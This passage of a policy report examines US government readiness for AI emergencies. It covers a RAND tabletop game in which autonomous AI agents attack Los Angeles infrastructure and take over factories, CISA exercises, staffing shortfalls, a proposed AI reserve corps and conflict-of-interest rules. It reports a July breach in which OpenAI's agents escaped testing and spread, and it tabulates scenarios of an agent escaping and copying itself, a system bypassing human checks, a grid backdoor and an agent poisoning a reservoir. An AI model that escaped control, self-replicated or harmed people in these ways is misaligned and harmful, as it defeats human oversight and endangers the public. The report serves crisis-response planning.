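In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

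The participants' decisions in the first turn depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they saw a need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The president could hardly prepare to confront China while asking for its help, so participants looked for steps that made sense in every case. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

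In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the agents but was unsure how. Participants also wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they did not know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors. They asked for a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, backup systems for finance, food and healthcare, and communications that the agents had not compromised. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the response needed.

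These findings are useful evidence of what senior officials would ask for, but weaker evidence of what would happen, because 33 of the 50 participants were analysts and one run had no current or former principal. The organisers also revealed the cause in the second turn, so participants did not have to keep working it out, which was the problem they found hardest. Nobody played an AI developer or a cloud company, so the game could not test whether either would respond when officials called.

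RAND has since published results from other scenarios, including Viral Uplift, an exercise about AI and biology. The proposals from that exercise included better disease surveillance and ways to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities. Both exercises led to calls for early warning and rapid analysis, which suggests that a government could start on those before it knows which crisis it will face.

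### Exercises run by governments

CISA held an early tabletop exercise on AI in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, responding to a simulated cyberattack on an AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Amazon's cloud division and Palantir also took part. CISA did not disclose the scenario. An official said the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to call. CISA meant to use the lessons in the playbook it published in January 2025.

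That exercise included the companies missing from RAND's game, but it was about sharing information on an attack. A company willing to share information may still resist an order to shut down its own model.

Public accounts of later government exercises are scarce. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI for people from government, universities and business (CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*). In the United States, an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would require classified and unclassified exercises on how advanced AI could cause a national security crisis.

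The most useful next exercise would probably be a replay of the July breach with OpenAI, Hugging Face and a cloud company. It could start with the alert of 27 June and give each participant only the information it had at the time. Officials could then measure how long it took to connect the two companies' evidence, and check whether anyone had the authority to keep the tests stopped.

### How many experts governments have

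CISA is recovering from deep staff cuts. Nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, had left or been removed from active service by mid-2025, according to an August 2026 letter from several Democrats in Congress (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026)).

The government argued that a smaller agency could still do the job. In January 2026 the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told Congress that CISA needed the right workforce, "not a larger one, but a more capable and skilled one", Utility Dive reported. "We have the staff that we need," he added. But two months earlier, in a memo to employees obtained by Cybersecurity Dive, he had written that CISA had a vacancy rate of about 40 per cent in key areas and that the cuts had limited its ability to support national security.

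By spring 2026 the government was planning to hire again at CISA, although its budget proposal would cut as much as $707 million and 766 posts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, set a target of about 2,800 employees, up from roughly 2,200, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* (2026). DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026) reports that about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance by September. If they all started and nobody else left, CISA would still be about 350 people short of the target.

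A headcount is a poor measure of skills, however. The lawmakers who wrote the August letter said little is known about how CISA has replaced the knowledge it lost, and they asked the Government Accountability Office to find out (Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Even a fully staffed CISA might have few people who understand both AI and hacking. An official interviewed for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) said the cyber agencies had an acute shortage of people who can manage projects that combine the two.

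CAISI had just over 20 staff in late 2025, according to the same study, about a fifth of the number of technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. The United States also has AI experts in the NSA, the Pentagon and the national laboratories, but nobody in Washington has a complete list of them. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, but some have since left.

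The Trump administration's main effort to recruit technical staff is the US Tech Force. OPM, the federal personnel office, promises "unprecedented cross-government coordination". But LawAI's *US Tech Force* points out that agencies must hire, train and pay the recruits themselves. An agency with a shrinking budget may not be able to do so.

The government is right that it cannot keep hundreds of leading AI researchers on the payroll for an emergency that may never come, because they would be very expensive and their knowledge would soon be out of date. That is a reason to borrow experts in a crisis, but not to cut the permanent staff who would have to brief and supervise them.

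### How long it takes to borrow an expert

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, studied how the federal government could bring in outside experts within days. It described seven crises that it considered plausible within two to five years:

| Crisis | What outside experts would do |
|---|---|
| A public model infers secrets about US spy satellites from open sources | Find out what it has revealed and check other models |
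| A military warning system raises false alarms and gets round human checks | Find the cause and restore human control |
| A foreign state activates a hidden function in AI that protects the power grid | Look for the trigger and design manual overrides |
| An AI agent built for spying escapes during a test and copies itself | Help cloud companies recognise and remove the copies |
| Hackers steal and publish a model that can help design biological weapons | Assess the danger and help secure other models |
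| Attackers use a commercial model to create a new pathogen | Trace the model and repair its safeguards |
| A drug company's AI agent tries to poison a reservoir | Shut down the agent and look for other plots |

The fourth scenario came fairly close to the July breach, eight months before it happened, although OpenAI had not built its agents for spying.

The study found three main ways to hire someone for a short period. An exchange scheme under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the government share the cost with the expert's employer, but excludes for-profit companies, where most of the relevant experts work. Agencies can appoint people from companies as consultants, but cannot give them work that regular employees already do. "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but the government cannot share the cost with the employer. Hiring someone in any of these ways usually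 takes three to six months.

Security clearance can take even longer. A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often more than a year. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict it so heavily that it is little help. Foreign citizens, who make up a large share of AI researchers in the United States, cannot get a clearance. Once they start work, new staff normally wait a few weeks for a computer, a badge and access to files.

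If, on 13 July 2026, the day Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, the government had begun to hire an expert, that person would probably have started work in October at the earliest. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down the last version it found.

### A reserve of outside experts

The institute's main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs but get clearances in advance and train together, perhaps twice a year. The government could call each member up for as many as 130 days a year, with job protection like that of military reservists. Employers could top up members' government pay where the law allows.

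The study leaves open who should run the corps. The White House has prestige but little capacity to run operations, and a new president might abandon the scheme. The Energy Department has scientists but does not specialise in emergencies. NIST has CAISI, which is already overstretched. Homeland Security has the most relevant experience, but several researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to join a scheme it ran. Recruitment matters more than experience, because an inexperienced agency can learn to run a call-up if enough people have joined.

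A first-time Top Secret clearance costs the government more than $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost a little over $1 million. Pay, training and a permanent office would cost more.

The Trump administration has adopted part of the idea. In June 2026 the White House gave officials 120 days to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed in early October with no obvious public launch. ARI warns that the reserve has no dedicated money or lasting legal basis, and wants Congress to create a reserve by law (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*). The America First Policy Institute, which is much closer to the administration, has also called for a part-time reserve, as part of the Tech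 Force.

An AI company under attack would need its best security staff just when the government called them up as reservists. Hospitals face the same problem when an army mobilises reservists who work as doctors. The government should therefore recruit several times as many people as it expects to use, and draw many of them from universities and non-profit laboratories.

### Staffing one desk around the clock

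Outside experts can help only after someone in government has answered the call and understood it. The following example assumes eight-hour shifts, a 40-hour week and 56 days a year of time off and training: 25 days of leave, ten public holidays, six sick days and 15 days of training and exercises.

| | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Time the desk must be staffed | 8,760 |
| Half-hour handovers, three times a day | 548 |
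| Total work | 9,308 |
| One person's paid hours | 2,080 |
| Time off and training | 448 |
| Hours one person can work at the desk | 1,632 |

Dividing 9,308 by 1,632 gives 5.7, so one desk needs six trained people. Assuming also that each person costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the desk costs $1.2 million a year. Putting two people on every shift would require 12, more than half of CAISI's staff in late 2025.

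If 40 per cent of the six posts were empty, the same vacancy rate as in CISA's key areas, the remaining staff could cover only about 63 per cent of the hours. The gaps would probably fall on nights and weekends.

A small institute could have an existing emergency centre answer its calls instead of running its own desk, provided that the centre's duty officers had enough training to recognise an AI emergency. A specialist could be on call at home, ready to join them within 30 minutes. With six specialists, each would be on call one week in six. This is much cheaper than running a separate desk, but managers would have to test it with unannounced calls at night.

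### Computers and emergency money

Responders also need somewhere safe to examine a dangerous model or stolen data. The June memorandum ordered a plan, due within 90 days, for high-security computing facilities and an AI test range, but it made both depend on money from Congress and gave no cost estimate.

Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's responders in July, which gives governments good reason to keep open-weight models they can run themselves. A server with eight high-end AI chips typically costs several hundred thousand dollars, and someone has to test each new model before responders rely on it. Under the memorandum, national security agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on. This requirement could protect military and intelligence staff, but not hospitals or companies like Hugging Face.

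Emergency money has to be available before anyone declares an emergency. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests that disaster funds could help pay for reservists after a declaration, but the government might never declare an emergency over an AI agent that has broken into only a few companies. A small fund under the lead agency's control could pay for the first days of the response. The government could also sign contracts in advance, much as FEMA arranges supplies before a hurricane, and pay only for the hours worked.

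Even permanent staff depend on Congress passing a budget. In February 2026, CISA expected to furlough most of its workforce if funding lapsed, which would have weakened its response to cyberattacks (Defense One, *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown*, 2026). Congress could keep AI and cyber responders working through a shutdown by funding them for several years at a time.

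### When responders work for the companies involved

Many of the people who best understand a frontier model own shares in the company that made it. Federal ethics rules restrict officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and few experts would sell their shares for two weeks of government work. Members of the proposed corps would serve as a type of temporary official subject to somewhat looser rules, and agencies could restrict their access to particular information or grant waivers case by case. Contractors are largely exempt from the rules for individual officials, but they may not make decisions reserved for the government, so an agency needs enough experts of its own to judge their advice.

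A company also has self-interested reasons to lend staff. Helping with the response may improve its reputation after its model has caused harm, and its employees might learn a competitor's secrets. Excluding everyone connected to an AI company would avoid these conflicts of interest, but would leave out many of the people most likely to understand the problem.

It would be better to separate the job of stopping an incident from the job of checking that it is over. In a case like the July breach, OpenAI's engineers should explain the logs and help stop the agents, since nobody else could do it as fast. They should not decide whether the shutdown is complete or advise on whether the company may restart its tests. Engineers from a rival should not do so either, because the rival might gain customers if the model stayed offline. Staff from CAISI, a national laboratory or a non-profit could do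 this work, as long as the government, rather than the company, sets its scope.

Reservists should declare their employers, shares and recent jobs when they join and update the list every year. A duty officer who needs help at 3 am can then see at once who may read a company's logs.
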